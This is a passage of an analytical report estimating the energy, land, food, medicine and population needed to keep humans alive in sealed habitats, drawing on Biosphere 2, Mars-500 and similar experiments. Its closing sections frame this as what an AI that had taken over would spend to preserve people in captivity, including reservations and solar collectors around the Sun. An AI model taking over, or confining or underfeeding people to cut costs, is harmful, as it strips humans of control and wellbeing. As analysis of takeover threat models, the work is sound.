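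That total covers only the people inside. They had a workshop with a lathe, a milling machine and welding equipment, but outside staff ran the energy centre and supported the crew. The equipment was also new, and pumps and seals that last two years may not last twenty.

Lunar Palace 1's crews worked eight hours a day, or up to 56 hours a week. That total includes food preparation and health tests as well as tending plants and processing waste, so it is only an upper limit for upkeep. At Zabel's planning figure of 13 hours per square metre per year for a greenhouse on Mars, the 50 square metres needed for one person's diet would take about 12.5 hours a week. Biosphere 2's crew spent only about 6 hours per square metre per year, including animal care and cooking, but each of them had 250 square metres to look after.

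### Spare parts and outside power

On the space station, machines do much of the work that plants and soil do in these facilities, so spare parts matter more. NASA's planners have a standard daily rate for food but none for spares. The mass of spares needed depends on the equipment and on how much risk the mission accepts, and it rises steeply as the required probability of having enough parts approaches 100%.

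Suppose a habitat has 100 essential components, all of different types, and each fails at random once every three years on average. Over those three years, the crew should expect 100 failures, but to be 99 per cent sure of never running out of any part, they would need six spares of each type, or 600 in all. If ten identical habitats shared one store, it would need about 24 spares of each type, or 2.4 per habitat. The same 24 would last a single habitat thirty years if the parts did not deteriorate in storage.

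Power failures leave less time for repairs. The operator of Biosphere 2 warns that a power failure on a sunny summer day could cause irreparable damage after 20 minutes. Nelson, Burgess and colleagues report that sunlight brought in up to about 7,500 kilowatts of heat. The air weighed only about 170 tonnes, so if a third of that heat stayed in the air, its temperature would rise by about 17 degrees in 20 minutes. The building therefore has a large gas-fuelled generator and a diesel one as backup.

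A power cut becomes dangerous more slowly in a room lit by lamps, because the lamps are the main source of heat and they go off too. The crew of Lunar Palace 1 would have had about a day before carbon dioxide became dangerous, and chemical absorbent could have extended that by weeks. Without light, the crops would eventually die, and replanting would help only if the stored food lasted until the next harvest.

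### A fault or a lasting property

Drift is arguably a fault, because its causes have often been specific and avoidable. A builder who knows about Biosphere 2's oxygen loss can use less organic matter, seal the concrete and install an oxygen generator. Lunar Palace 1 kept its oxygen near normal for a year. Even Biosphere 2 may have been approaching balance. Allen and colleagues quote the ecologist H. T. Odum, who judged after 26 months that the soil's respiration was slowly declining and that plant production would eventually match it. Over the last eight months, after staff added oxygen, the level fell by about 0.15 percentage points a month, compared with 0.25 in 1992. Most of those months were in spring and summer, though, when plants produce more, so the season may explain some of the difference.

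Replacing the oxygen would also have taken fairly little power and water. Biosphere 2 lost about 3.2 kg per person per day, and by Miyajima's figures for station-type machines, making that much from water would have taken roughly 2.2 kilowatts per person. The enclosure alone already used about 88 kilowatts per person. Making the oxygen would have used about 29 kg of water a day in total, from a stock of more than 4,000 tonnes. MacCallum pointed out that recovering oxygen from carbon dioxide in the air would not have worked, because even in summer the air was only 0.12 per cent carbon dioxide.

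The opposing view is that small systems will keep drifting because of their size. Their flows are large relative to their stocks, so a slight mismatch between inflow and outflow soon changes a stock substantially. They may also lack processes that occur on Earth, such as the breakdown of nitrous oxide by ultraviolet light. Imported food leaves a residue. The crew of Lunar Palace 1 could store it, but a longer run would have needed more storage or a way to remove it.

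The evidence suggests that engineers can remove a particular drift once they understand it, but that a small system will still need instruments, reserves and someone to act on the readings. Biosphere 2's oxygen level had been falling for 16 months before staff added more, and the cause was still uncertain. A slower change, such as a build-up of salt or soil disease, could take longer to notice and correct.

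Sealed ecosystems with no people inside can last for decades. Nelson, Burgess and colleagues describe flasks of seawater, sand, algae and microbes that the biologist Clair Folsome sealed as early as 1968, with life still in them about 25 years later. A flask can settle into any state in which some microbes survive, but a system that supports people must keep its air within a narrow range and its crops producing food.

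No crewed system has stayed closed for longer than Biosphere 2's two years, and that run needed oxygen from outside. Dempster argues that tests should last as long as the intended use, which could mean decades. The main closures in Siberia, Arizona, Japan and China add up to only about five and a half years of operation. Nobody died in them, but if such systems had a lethal failure every two years on average, there would still be about a 6 per cent chance of seeing none in that time. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that lethal failures happen less than once a century on average would take about 300 system-years without one, such as 30 identical habitats running for ten years each.

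## What confinement does to people and what it costs to prevent

People with enough air, water and food can still fall ill, turn against one another or want to leave. The cost of keeping them alive therefore depends on the standard the habitat must meet.

| Standard | What it adds to air, water and food |
|---|---|
| Bodily survival | Shelter, sanitation, room to lie down and move, treatment of injuries and infections |
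| Lasting health | A complete diet, exercise, bright days and dark nights, continuing medical care, company |
| A life the inhabitants would accept | Privacy, some choice of companions, contact with people elsewhere, worthwhile work, control over their own lives |

Crewed tests have shown that small groups can survive in a sealed habitat for two years and mostly stay healthy. The tests provide much less evidence about what people would accept, because all the participants were volunteers.

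### Two years on too little food

The first crew of Biosphere 2 went short of food because the farm produced less than they had expected. Silverstone and Nelson record an average of 1,789 kilocalories a day in October 1991, the first full month, rising to 2,609 in the last. Everyone received the same portions regardless of size. After a year the crew had lost an average of 17 per cent of their weight. The losses ranged from 11 per cent for one woman to 29 per cent for the heaviest man, who went from 94.5 kg to 67.5 kg.

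That man had been overweight, but others had little weight to lose. After six months, the lightest woman, who was 164 cm tall, weighed 42.8 kg. Her body mass index was 15.9, and the World Health Organization (WHO) classes anything below 16 as severe thinness. Judging by the crew's heights and weights, at least four of the eight were underweight at some point in the first year.

Walford and MacCallum (2002), in *Calorie restriction in biosphere 2*, compared the crew's blood and blood pressure inside the building with measurements taken outside it:

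| Measure | Change inside |
|---|---|
| Blood pressure, systolic | −25% |
| Blood pressure, diastolic | −22% |
| Cholesterol | −30% |
| Blood sugar | −21% |
| Insulin | −42% |
| White blood cells | −31% |
| T3, a thyroid hormone | −19% |

Rodents and monkeys on restricted diets show similar changes. Roy Walford and MacCallum, who were both members of the crew, conclude that it stayed in excellent health. Walford was also the crew's doctor and had long promoted eating less as a way to live longer. He told Cabinet's *Ingestion / Planet in a Bottle* that any other physician would have thought the crew were starving. Lower cholesterol and blood pressure are usually good signs, but a fall in white cells could weaken the immune system. A two-year study of eight people is also too small and too short to reveal slow effects on bones or fertility.

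The crew's bodies partly adapted. Within a week of leaving, five of them spent a day in a chamber that measured their energy use. They used about 6 per cent less energy than others of the same age, sex and build, mostly because they moved less. Six months later they had regained their weight but still used less energy than expected.

Underfeeding saves power, which could matter to anyone trying to keep people alive as cheaply as possible. Each crew member ate only about 1,780 kilocalories a day in the first six months, but used about 2,560 a day near the end of the closure. Growing the 780-kilocalorie difference as wheat, at the yield of the best German trial, would take about 1.7 kilowatts of lighting per person.

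The crew easily filled other gaps in the diet with a daily supplement. The food supplied only 1 per cent of the recommended vitamin D and 19 per cent of the vitamin B12. The crew's skin could not make vitamin D because the glass blocked ultraviolet light.

Silverstone and Nelson report that the quality of a day's cooking also affected the crew's morale and that a new dish became a treat. The crew saved food for feasts and competed to cook the best meal. Several refused to eat taro, a starchy root that grew well in the shade. A nutritionally adequate diet might therefore fail because people will not eat it.

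### Light, movement and gut microbes

In a sealed building, lamps may have to replace the daily cycle of sunlight that sets the body's clock. Researchers compared two kinds of lighting in 45-day simulated space missions with sixteen volunteers at NASA's habitat in Houston. Half lived under steady white light. The others had bluer light by day, about three times as bright in the main workspace, and very dim light before bed. The changing light kept their body clocks better aligned and improved their scores on attention tests. All sixteen slept only five hours on weeknights, so the benefit might be smaller for people who get enough sleep.

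People in small habitats also tend to lose muscle. In the 180-day experiment in Shenzhen, the four crew members' average weight fell from 64 to 61 kg and their lean mass from 54 to 52 kg, according to *Multi-System Adaptation to Confinement During the 180-Day Controlled Ecological Life Support System*. One man's lean mass and body water fell by about 15 per cent, compared with an average of 7 per cent for the others. Blood counts stayed normal, and nobody had a serious medical or psychological problem.

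Gut microbes may affect mood. In *Positive mood-related gut microbiota in a long-term closed environment*, Hao, Meng and colleagues (2023) matched 103 stool samples from the Lunar Palace 365 crews with mood questionnaires from the same days. Four species of bacteria were more common when people felt better, and stressed rats improved when the researchers gave them these bacteria. The crew stayed mentally healthy throughout, so the study covers only ordinary changes in mood. Samples from only eight people cannot establish that the bacteria caused those changes.

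A larger set of samples from the same crews suggests that disturbances can have lasting effects on gut microbes. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) analysed 376 samples in *Temporal dynamics of human gut microbiota revealed by the "Lunar Palace 365"*. Each person's microbes settled into one of several stable states, which differed widely between people even though they shared food, air and water. Simulated window blackouts and power cuts shifted the microbes into other states, and they were slow to return, an effect the paper calls "ecological memory". A change in microbes is not an illness, and the experiment was too short to show whether such shifts eventually harm anyone.

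These findings are relevant to the cheapest diets. Hao and colleagues think the helpful bacteria work partly by fermenting fibre, which glycerol lacks and bacterial powder may not supply in a useful form. In the mixed diet of bacteria, glycerol and wheat described earlier, the wheat would provide about 16 grams of fibre a day if people ate the whole grain, compared with the 25 to 30 grams that health authorities usually recommend. Nobody has lived on such a diet long enough to show whether the difference matters.

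### Living with the same few people

The first Biosphere 2 crew split into two factions. ExplorersWeb's *NASA Astronauts Return from ‘Mars’* attributes the split to hunger and low oxygen. Jane Poynter, one of the eight crew members, later said the two groups of four disagreed mainly about how the project's managers were running it. Friendships ended, but both groups kept farming and repairing the building together until the two years ended. Better food might have eased the tension but left the dispute unresolved.

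The most detailed psychological measurements come from Mars-500, a simulated flight to Mars in Moscow. Six men aged 27 to 38 lived in a sealed set of modules for 520 days, from June 2010 to November 2011. Basner, Dinges and colleagues (2014) tracked the crew's movement with wrist sensors, tested their mood and alertness every week, and reported the results in *Psychological and Behavioral Changes during Confinement in a 520-Day Simulated Interplanetary Mission*. The table gives the crew's average scores on scales from 0 to 100.

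| Score | Days 1–130 | Days 131–260 | Days 261–390 | Days 391–520 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 1.5 | 1.4 | 3.1 | 2.8 |
| Confusion | 4.6 | 4.6 | 6.9 | 7.7 |
| Feeling sick | 9.4 | 9.1 | 13.2 | 12.7 |
| Physical exhaustion | 23.4 | 20.5 | 20.4 | 18.0 |
| Workload | 43.2 | 33.4 | 30.3 | 32.0 |

Depression roughly doubled in the second half but stayed low on average. The men differed widely, and only two of the six showed no disturbance. One reported some symptoms of depression in 93 per cent of weeks, reaching mild to moderate levels in more than a tenth of them. Another developed lasting insomnia and often performed badly on the alertness test. Two others drifted away from the crew's normal sleeping hours within the first few months.

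The men reported conflicts with mission control five times as often as conflicts with one another. Two of the men accounted for 85 per cent of all the conflicts. The men may have understated their problems, since most of the measures relied on their own answers and they knew the public was watching the mission. The questionnaire also left out its usual question about suicidal thoughts, for reasons of cultural sensitivity.

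The men took longer to fall asleep once confinement began, and this continued after it ended, according to a review, *Sleep in Isolated, Confined, and Extreme (ICE)*.

Antarctic stations provide larger samples. Lawrence Palinkas and colleagues interviewed 313 people at the end of a winter at two American stations and found that about 5 per cent had a diagnosable psychiatric disorder. Manjarrez's *Sleep Study in Antarctica Explores Role of Cultural Differences* reports research suggesting that habits such as napping may affect how well people cope. Winter crews breathe outside air, eat stored food and can go outdoors, so their experience is better evidence about isolation and darkness than about life in a sealed system.

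NASA has run two 378-day simulations of life on Mars, called CHAPEA, each with a crew of four in a building in Houston. Suzanne Bell, a NASA psychologist, told Texas Standard's *Back on ‘Earth’* that the first was a success and noted that the crew stayed intact throughout. Nobody had to leave, but that is only weak evidence of well-being. The first crew's commander, Kelly Haston, found separation from family and friends the hardest part and thought she could have stood the other restrictions for another year.

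The second crew entered on 19 October 2025 and came out on 31 October 2026. They had no windows and no live calls home (Loggins, 2026, *CHAPEA Mission 2 Crew Reflects After 378 Days on Simulated Mars*). NASA's *CHAPEA Mission 2* lists further stresses, including equipment failures, messages delayed by 22 minutes and a two-week loss of communication. After leaving, the crew began two weeks of debriefing (Jspace News, 2026, *NASA's second yearlong simulated Mars mission ends*). By early December NASA did not appear to have published any scientific results.

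### Volunteers and captives

These experiments used healthy adult volunteers, and organisers usually screened them carefully. The WHO estimates that about one person in eight worldwide has a mental disorder, and screening excludes most people with such disorders. Four of the six men in Mars-500 developed some disturbance despite selection and training, so an ordinary population would probably fare worse.

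The volunteers also knew when they would get out. In Mars-500, the men moved less and less for most of the mission, then became much more active near the end. Looking forward to release may explain the increase, but so could preparing to leave. The Lunar Palace team tested the effect of a false end date by unexpectedly adding five days to the last crew's 105-day stay, but that extension was too short to show much about confinement with no end.

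Most importantly, the Mars-500 crew could leave at any time, and one of the three men in BIOS-3's second long run did go home early. Antarctic winter crews are less free to leave, because aircraft can rarely reach inland stations in midwinter, but they too agreed to go and know roughly when the first plane will come.

Prisons show what can happen without these conditions. Solitary confinement appears to be the most harmful form of imprisonment. The United Nations defines it as 22 hours or more a day without meaningful human contact, and its rules forbid more than 15 days of it in a row. Fatos Kaba and colleagues (2014) examined records of almost 245,000 stays in New York City's jails and found that the 7.3 per cent of stays that included any solitary confinement accounted for 53 per cent of all acts of self-harm.

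Isolation probably did not cause all of that difference. Jails often isolate people who are already in trouble or unwell, and some prisoners hurt themselves to get out of solitary. Maureen O'Keefe and colleagues followed prisoners in Colorado for a year and found that those in isolation did not generally get worse. Many had been distressed from the start, and critics doubted that questionnaires could capture what was happening to them. The evidence is strong enough to justify treating company as a health requirement, but not to predict how many people isolation would harm.

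People held with others but without a release date are a closer comparison. Zachary Steel and colleagues (2006) surveyed 241 refugees in Sydney, some of whom the Australian government had detained on arrival. Those detained longer had worse depression and post-traumatic stress, and the difference remained an average of three years after release. The refugees had fled persecution and many feared deportation, so the study cannot isolate the effect of being locked up indefinitely.

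Captivity in a comfortable habitat could be better than prison or detention, since it need not involve punishment, violence or fear of deportation. It could also be worse, because prisoners can usually receive visits and most can expect release. No study has covered people who live in comfort, among friends, with no prospect of leaving. Volunteers' results are therefore best read as the favourable end of the range of outcomes.

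### Birth, childhood and old age

No experiment has covered birth, childhood or old age in a sealed habitat. Walford entered Biosphere 2 at 67, but the rest of the crew were between 27 and 42, and the crews of Mars-500 and Lunar Palace 365 were younger still. Nobody knows how air with several times the normal level of carbon dioxide would affect a pregnancy, or how meeting only a few people and never going outdoors would affect a child's development.

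The Bucharest Early Intervention Project suggests that children need the attention of particular adults as well as food and shelter. It randomly assigned 136 young children from Romanian institutions to either foster families or continued institutional care. At four and a half, those placed with families scored about eight points higher on intelligence tests. Both groups had food, beds and medical care, and the main difference was this attention. Raising children well therefore takes a lot of adults' time, which neither the energy figures nor the crews' working hours include.

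### Living space

The table compares the space each person had. The Biosphere 2 figures exclude the farm and wild areas, and the volume for Lunar Palace 1 is based on a uniform ceiling height.

| Habitat | People | Longest stay, days | Volume per person, m³ | Floor per person, m² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIOS-3, living quarters | 3 | 180 | 26 | 11 |
| Mars-500, living module | 6 | 520 | 25 | 12 |
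| Mars-500, all modules | 6 | 520 | 92 | 40 |
| Lunar Palace 1, living area | 4 | 200 | 31 | 10 |
| CHAPEA | 4 | 378 | Not stated | 39 |
| Biosphere 2, living quarters | 8 | 730 | 1,375 | 125 |

*Technical data of modules* gives the dimensions for Mars-500, and *Astronauts Just Finished a Year-Long Mars Habitat Simulation* (Kluger, 2026) gives CHAPEA's floor area as 1,700 square feet. An expert panel convened by NASA recommended at least 25 cubic metres of usable space per person for a trip to Mars, about as much as crews had in three of these living areas. Those three crews also had other rooms, such as a gym or a garden, so their experience doesn't show whether people could tolerate having only 25 cubic metres each.

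Private space can be very small if people have somewhere else to go. The bedrooms in Mars-500 measured only 2.8 to 3.2 square metres, about half the 6 square metres that the Council of Europe's anti-torture committee sets as the minimum for a single prison cell. The main difference from a cell was that the men could leave. They put up with the bedrooms for 520 days, though they used the medical module more than planned because it had a bigger bed.

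Each person would need 30 to 50 square metres for crops. Adding about 40 square metres of living space would roughly double the floor area per person but have a much smaller effect on energy use.

### Energy, medicine and freedom

Good indoor lighting takes little power compared with growing food. Lighting 20 square metres at 1,000 lux, far brighter than most living rooms, takes 20,000 lumens. An LED lamp that gives 150 lumens per watt would draw about 133 watts to do this, or an average of 78 watts if it is on for 14 hours a day. The next table compares this with rough estimates for other needs.

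| Need | Assumption | Average power per person |
|---|---|---|
| Daylight substitute | 1,000 lux on 20 m² for 14 hours | 80 W |
| Fresh air and extra rooms | Fans and ordinary lights | 20–70 W |
| Contact, music, films, study | Screens and a share of a network | 50–100 W |
| Physical activity | 560 kcal a day of extra food | 150 W as bacterial food, 1,250 W as lamp-grown wheat |

Physical activity takes the most electricity of these measures because active people need more food. In one test, 152 people who each spent a day shut in a small room used an average of about 1,940 kilocalories, 560 less than the 2,500 assumed in the earlier estimates. Keeping people inactive would therefore save more electricity than leaving them in dim light, but it would gradually ruin their health. The earlier totals already include the food for this activity because they assume a 2,500-kilocalorie diet.

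The other needs add roughly 150 to 250 watts. That is less than 5 per cent of the 5.6 kilowatts used for lighting in a wheat diet, and between about 8 and 21 per cent of the power for the mixed diet. These engineering estimates leave out the energy used to make the rooms and equipment.

Contact with people elsewhere also takes few resources if there is anyone to contact. CHAPEA's messages were slow because NASA was imitating the distance to Mars. Kluger quotes its second commander, Ross Elder, on the four-minute delay that an emoji could add. A habitat on Earth could offer live calls using a few watts, so withholding them would save almost no power.

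The cost of medical care is harder to estimate. Mars-500 had a 100-cubic-metre medical module with two beds for its crew of six, but it also had access to Moscow's hospitals. About two weeks into the first Biosphere 2 closure, Poynter cut off a fingertip in a rice-processing machine and left for several hours to have surgery. A habitat with no outside help would need its own surgeons, medicines and spare parts. The WHO has used a benchmark of 4.45 doctors, nurses and midwives per 1,000 people, or about one for every 225. A crew of six could not spare enough people to cover the main medical specialties, although robots might do some of the work.

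Social life also depends on the size of the group. In a group of four or eight, people have few possible friends or partners, meet nobody new, and cannot avoid someone who has become an enemy. No experiment has tested how large a group must be before these problems ease, and that size may differ from the number needed for a lasting population.

Growing food and maintaining the building filled much of the Biosphere 2 crew's week, and the Mars-500 crew took part in many of their mission's 91 experiments. Having machines run the habitat would save its residents a great deal of labour but also remove the most obvious thing for them to do. None of these studies tested how people would cope with years without necessary work.

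The resources needed to give people the freedom to move away depend on what is outside. On a reservation, where people live on open land and breathe Earth's air, they could move away from their neighbours without using more electricity. People can leave an enclosed habitat only if they have another one to go to. Several linked habitats would let them change companions or start again elsewhere, but the builder would need to keep some rooms empty and some food in reserve for newcomers.

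## From one person to a lasting population: what the total would be

A population that lasts for centuries has to replace its members, avoid inbreeding and recover from disasters. Estimates of the smallest founding group that could do this without newcomers range from 98 to 44,000 people. A habitat that grows its crops under lamps would use roughly 10 kilowatts per person, so the total would be between 1 and 440 megawatts, depending on the size of the group.

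### The smallest lasting population

The work needed for survival sets one lower limit on the population. Jean-Marc Salotti, an astronautics researcher in Bordeaux, put the minimum for a self-sufficient Mars colony at 110 people, according to Live Science's *Just 22 people are needed to colonize Mars*. His model compares the hours of work that survival takes with the hours the settlers have. Someone living alone would not have time to farm, smelt iron, and make solar cells and spacesuits. People in a group share what they produce, so the model divides the work per person on each task by a factor that grows with the number of people, n. For making oxygen the factor is n^0.7, so each of 100 people does about a twenty-fifth of the work that a lone settler would. For building a habitat it is n^0.3, so each does about a quarter. At 110 people the hours needed match the hours available, and social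 activities such as raising children and health care take up half of them.

The exponents are estimates that nobody has measured, and the model also seems to contain a mistake. Salotti allows ten hours a day for sleep, meals and washing, and treats a quarter of the population as unable to work. That leaves

(14 ÷ 24) × 0.75 ≈ 44 per cent

of all hours for work. The model uses 31 per cent, apparently because it multiplies the ten hours instead of the other fourteen. With the larger share, fewer than 110 people would be enough. If an AI's machines did most of the work, this limit would almost disappear.

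The figure of 22 people in Live Science's headline comes from a different simulation. It ran for 28 years, the colonists received regular supplies from Earth, and the colony counted as a success if ten people were still alive. A group that met this standard could still die out within a generation.

Inbreeding sets another limit, and machines do less to remove it. Marin (2017) recounts in *HERITAGE* that the anthropologist John Moore calculated that 150 to 180 founders would be enough for a 200-year journey through space. In *Computing the minimal crew*, Marin and Beluffi (2018) simulated a 6,300-year flight to the nearest star on a ship with room for 500. Their program pairs men and women at random, lets people have children between the ages of 32 and 40, and bans related couples. Women have three children on average until the ship is 90 per cent full. After that, nobody may conceive until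 enough people have died. In year 2500, a disaster strikes 30 per cent of the people on board.

About half of the simulated voyages succeeded with 50 founders, 94 to 98 per cent with 68, and all hundred with 98. These results depend on adjusting the birth rules every year. When Marin and Beluffi fixed the average at two children per woman and used Moore's narrower age limits, a population founded by 150 people died out about a tenth of the way through the voyage, and even one founded by 14,000 lasted only about 1,300 years.

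The figure of 98 counts only the founders. The population then grows to about 450 and stays there, so the ship has to support about 450 people. The program's ban on related couples can only exclude fairly close relatives. Seven generations back, a family tree has 128 places, more than the number of founders, so at least one ancestor must appear twice. Marin and Beluffi call 98 a lower limit because they left out mutation, selection and genetic drift (the random loss of gene variants in a small population).

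A standard formula shows how much drift matters. Turyshev (2026), in *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth*, gives it as

F = 1 − (1 − 1 ÷ 2Nₑ)^G

where F is the average inbreeding after G generations and Nₑ is the effective population, roughly the number of people who contribute equally to the next generation. A child of first cousins has an F of 6.25 per cent and a child of siblings 25 per cent. Suppose that all 450 people on Marin and Beluffi's ship counted towards Nₑ, which is generous, and that a generation lasts 36 years. After 6,300 years, F would be about 18 per cent. Marin and Beluffi themselves put the onset of harm at 5 per cent.

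Turyshev calculates that keeping F below 5 per cent for 40 generations, or about a thousand years, takes an effective population of 390. Keeping it below 1 per cent takes 1,990. Neither 5 per cent nor 1 per cent is a known safety threshold for people.

The total population has to be larger than this, because it includes children and old people. *Estimation of a genetically viable population for multigenerational interstellar voyaging* (Smith, 2014) recommends 40,000 travellers, of whom 23,400 could reproduce. At that ratio, Turyshev's two figures correspond to total populations of about 670 and 3,400. If some families were much larger than others, these totals would have to be higher.

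Smith's range is 14,000 to 44,000 for a voyage of only five generations. It is so high mainly because Smith wants about 10,000 people of breeding age to arrive and expects at least one severe catastrophe on the way. Centauri Dreams' *Optimal Worldship Populations* (2014) quotes Smith as saying that a crew of 10,000 could "survive even a bad disease sweep". Marin and Beluffi were estimating something different, the smallest group that survives under close control.

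Smith and Marin later worked on the problem together in *World ships* (Hein, Smith and colleagues, 2020), which suggests eight villages per ship, each with 500 to 1,000 people, or about 4,000 in all. *World ships* bases the village size partly on early farming villages around the world, which averaged about 1,100 people. People in those villages traded with and married neighbours a few kilometres away, so the villages are weaker evidence about a completely isolated group.

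Separate villages could quarantine a disease and resettle one another after a disaster. In one of Smith's simulations, isolated villages started with 1,000 people each and could grow to almost 6,000. One of them collapsed within the 210 years simulated, after a catastrophe left too few people of suitable age and sex to form couples. Smaller shocks also have long-lasting effects. Turyshev calculates that a stable population of 1,000 has about 13 births a year. If births fell by a quarter for five years, they would dip again 25 years later, when the smaller age groups became parents.

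Frozen sperm, eggs and embryos could add genetic diversity without adding people. Genetic Literacy Project's *Starship “Egg”* describes settlers who bring frozen embryos, so that the first women born in the colony can carry them instead of having children with their cousins. Freeze-dried mouse sperm has already produced offspring on Earth after almost six years on the space station. But as Turyshev points out, a colony with a bank of frozen samples would still need pregnancies, child care and equipment to keep the samples usable. The bank would also depend on women agreeing to bear children who were not genetically their own.

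With a reliable bank, several hundred people might be enough, and accidents, disease and the need for company would set the minimum. Without one, 1,000 to 4,000 people is a reasonable range, and Smith's 40,000 leaves a wide margin. The rest of this section uses 10,000 as a round number.

### The cost of each person

The table brings together the costs per person from the experiments and calculations so far, along with two estimates for a complete settlement.

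| What the figure covers | kW per person | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Energy in 2,500 kilocalories of food | 0.12 | Physical limit |
| Air and water machines on the space station, with food brought in | 0.3–0.9 | Measured cost |
| Food: 40% bacteria, 40% glycerol, 20% lamp-grown wheat | 1.2–1.9 | Engineering estimate |
| Lighting for wheat with the best current LEDs | 5.6 | Engineering estimate |
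| Settlement of 1,000 with lamp-grown crops | 11.8 | Engineering estimate |
| The same settlement making its own replacement equipment | 19.5 | Engineering estimate |
| BIOS-3, whole facility | 133–200 | Measured cost (installed power) |
| Biosphere 2, with its energy centre | About 160 | Measured cost (partly inferred) |

The range for the space station comes from two figures that differ, probably because they cover different equipment. Harper, Neal and colleagues give an average of 300 watts per crew member in *Life Support for a Low-Cost Lunar Settlement*, while the total of 5.3 kilowatts mentioned earlier comes to nearly 900 watts each for a crew of six.

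Turyshev's settlement is the most complete estimate. Each of its 1,000 residents has 50 square metres of crops, and the 11.8 kilowatts divide as follows:

| Use | kW per resident |
|---|---|
| Crop lamps | 6.7 |
| Removing the moisture that crops give off | 2.1 |
| Processing air and water | 1.5 |
| Food preparation, homes, clinics and computers | 1.0 |
| Circulation in the farm and habitat | 0.5 |

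Only 1.8 per cent of the lamps' electricity ends up as energy in the food. The allowances for air, water and services are assumptions, since nobody has run a habitat of this size. Varying the crop area and the strength of the lamps within plausible limits gives totals from 7.3 to 27.2 kilowatts.

*Electrical Requirements for a Spectrum of Multi-Stage Space Farms* (Meyer, 2023) gives an even wider range, from 1 to 117 kilowatts per person for 100 people. The low figure is for an early settlement that has bioreactors but is still building most of its farm, and the high figure is for a farm that produces a surplus for others. Pumps and fans use most of the power in most of the designs. Meyer deliberately made cautious assumptions, such as lamps that never go off and fans that move all the farm's air 15 times an hour, so the upper figure is a poor guide to what people need to survive.

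A habitat with lamp-grown wheat needs 5.6 kilowatts per person for crop lighting, 0.3 to 0.9 for air and water, and about 0.2 for daylight lamps, fans and screens. Cooling adds a quarter to a third, which brings the total to between 7.5 and 9 kilowatts. Some light will miss the leaves, and Turyshev's estimate is higher, so 10 kilowatts is a fair round figure for calculating totals. A habitat that makes most of its food with bacteria and chemistry needs between 2 and 4 kilowatts per person, or about 3. This second figure is much less certain because nobody has lived on that diet.

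### Totals for a village, a city and everyone

| | Per person | 100 people | 10,000 | 1 million | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy in the food alone | 0.12 kW | 12 kW | 1.2 MW | 120 MW | 1 TW |
| Habitat with mostly synthesized food | 3 kW | 300 kW | 30 MW | 3 GW | 24 TW |
| Habitat with lamp-grown crops | 10 kW | 1 MW | 100 MW | 10 GW | 80 TW |
| Turyshev's settlement, making its own equipment | 19.5 kW | 2 MW | 195 MW | 19.5 GW | 156 TW |
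| At BIOS-3's installed power | 133–200 kW | 13–20 MW | 1.3–2 GW | 133–200 GW | 1,100–1,600 TW |
| At Biosphere 2's consumption | 160 kW | 16 MW | 1.6 GW | 160 GW | 1,300 TW |

One large AI data centre already uses enough electricity for a lasting population. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (Epoch AI, September 2026) lists the computing equipment at Colossus 2, then the largest in operation, at 946 megawatts. At 10 kilowatts per person, that would support about 95,000 people, more than twice Smith's recommended number. Ten thousand people would need 100 megawatts, about a tenth of that power. Even at Biosphere 2's rate, Colossus 2's power would support almost 6,000 people.

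Housing all eight billion people in enclosed habitats with lamp-grown crops would take 80 terawatts of electricity. That is four times the average rate at which the world now uses energy of all kinds (about 20 terawatts), and more than twenty times the rate at which it uses electricity (about 3.5 terawatts). Turyshev allows 30 tonnes of equipment per resident, half of it factories, vehicles and tools. The total would be 240 billion tonnes, which is more than the weight of steel the world would produce in a century at the present rate.

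Sunlight is far more plentiful. Earth intercepts about 174,000 terawatts, so 80 terawatts is less than 0.05 per cent of it. Solar panels that turn a fifth of the light into electricity would yield about 36 watts per square metre on average, allowing for night and cloud. Each person would need about 280 square metres of panels, and eight billion people would need 2.2 million square kilometres, or 1.5 per cent of the world's land.

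Discussions of AI takeover often use a much lower figure. *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that a person needs about 100 watts to live and eight billion people need 800 gigawatts. A hundred watts, or about 2,070 kilocalories a day, is a fair estimate of what the body uses, but it leaves out the energy needed to produce the food. Producing the mixed diet for everyone would take 10 to 15 terawatts, and growing the food as wheat under the best current lamps would take about 45. The complete habitats need 30 to 100 times as much as the 800 gigawatts. The page argues that an AI without concern for people would not give up even 800 gigawatts, so correcting the number does not weaken its conclusion.

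### A reservation or an enclosed habitat

All of these electricity figures are the price of replacing the biosphere. People on a reservation, breathing Earth's air and farming in its sunlight, would need land and very little added energy. Farming data give a range for how much land:

| Basis | Land per person, m² |
|---|---|
| Best rice and soybean fields | 160 |
| Wheat at the world average yield, calories only | 870 |
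| Mixed diet with meat, calculated for a spaceship | 900 |
| World cropland today | 2,000 |
| World cropland and pasture today | 6,000 |

The first figure is from Meyer's comparison of a dense space farm, which would feed 61 people per hectare, with the best fields on Earth. The spaceship figure is from *Numerical constraints on the size of generation ships from total energy expenditure* (2019), in which Marin, Beluffi and colleagues calculated that 0.45 square kilometres could feed 500 people. They assumed the crew would grow crops with their roots in nutrient mist and raise animals in the ordinary way. The last two rows are the world's farmland divided by its population. They include land that grows animal feed and fuel, so people who ate mostly plants would need less.

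If each person needs 2,000 square metres, 10,000 people need 20 square kilometres and a million people need 2,000 square kilometres, which is less than the area of Luxembourg. Farmers without tractors or factory-made fertiliser would need several times as much, and any community also needs woodland, water and a reserve for bad years. Even at a hectare each, a million people would need less than 0.01 per cent of the world's land.

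The land takes little to maintain only because the rest of the planet keeps it habitable. Averaged over the year, about 360 kilowatts of sunlight falls on 2,000 square metres, 36 times the electricity that the lamp-lit habitat needs. The rain comes from distant oceans, and the air mixes across the whole globe. If the rest of the planet were too hot or poisonous, an agent could keep 20 square kilometres at a comfortable temperature, with breathable air, only by putting a roof over them, which would turn the reservation into an enclosed habitat.

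A reservation therefore needs a habitable Earth, whether it holds ten thousand people or eight billion. Providing this takes no extra resources if an agent has no other use for the planet's sunlight and climate. *If Anyone Builds It* describes agents that would have other uses, such as boiling off the oceans to cool computers or surrounding the Sun with solar collectors. Earth receives one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, so leaving it in sunlight would only slightly reduce the energy collected. But the builder would have to keep a gap in the collectors lined up with Earth, because collectors closer to the Sun naturally orbit faster than the planet. It might also have to aim the collectors' infrared radiation elsewhere to keep Earth from overheating.

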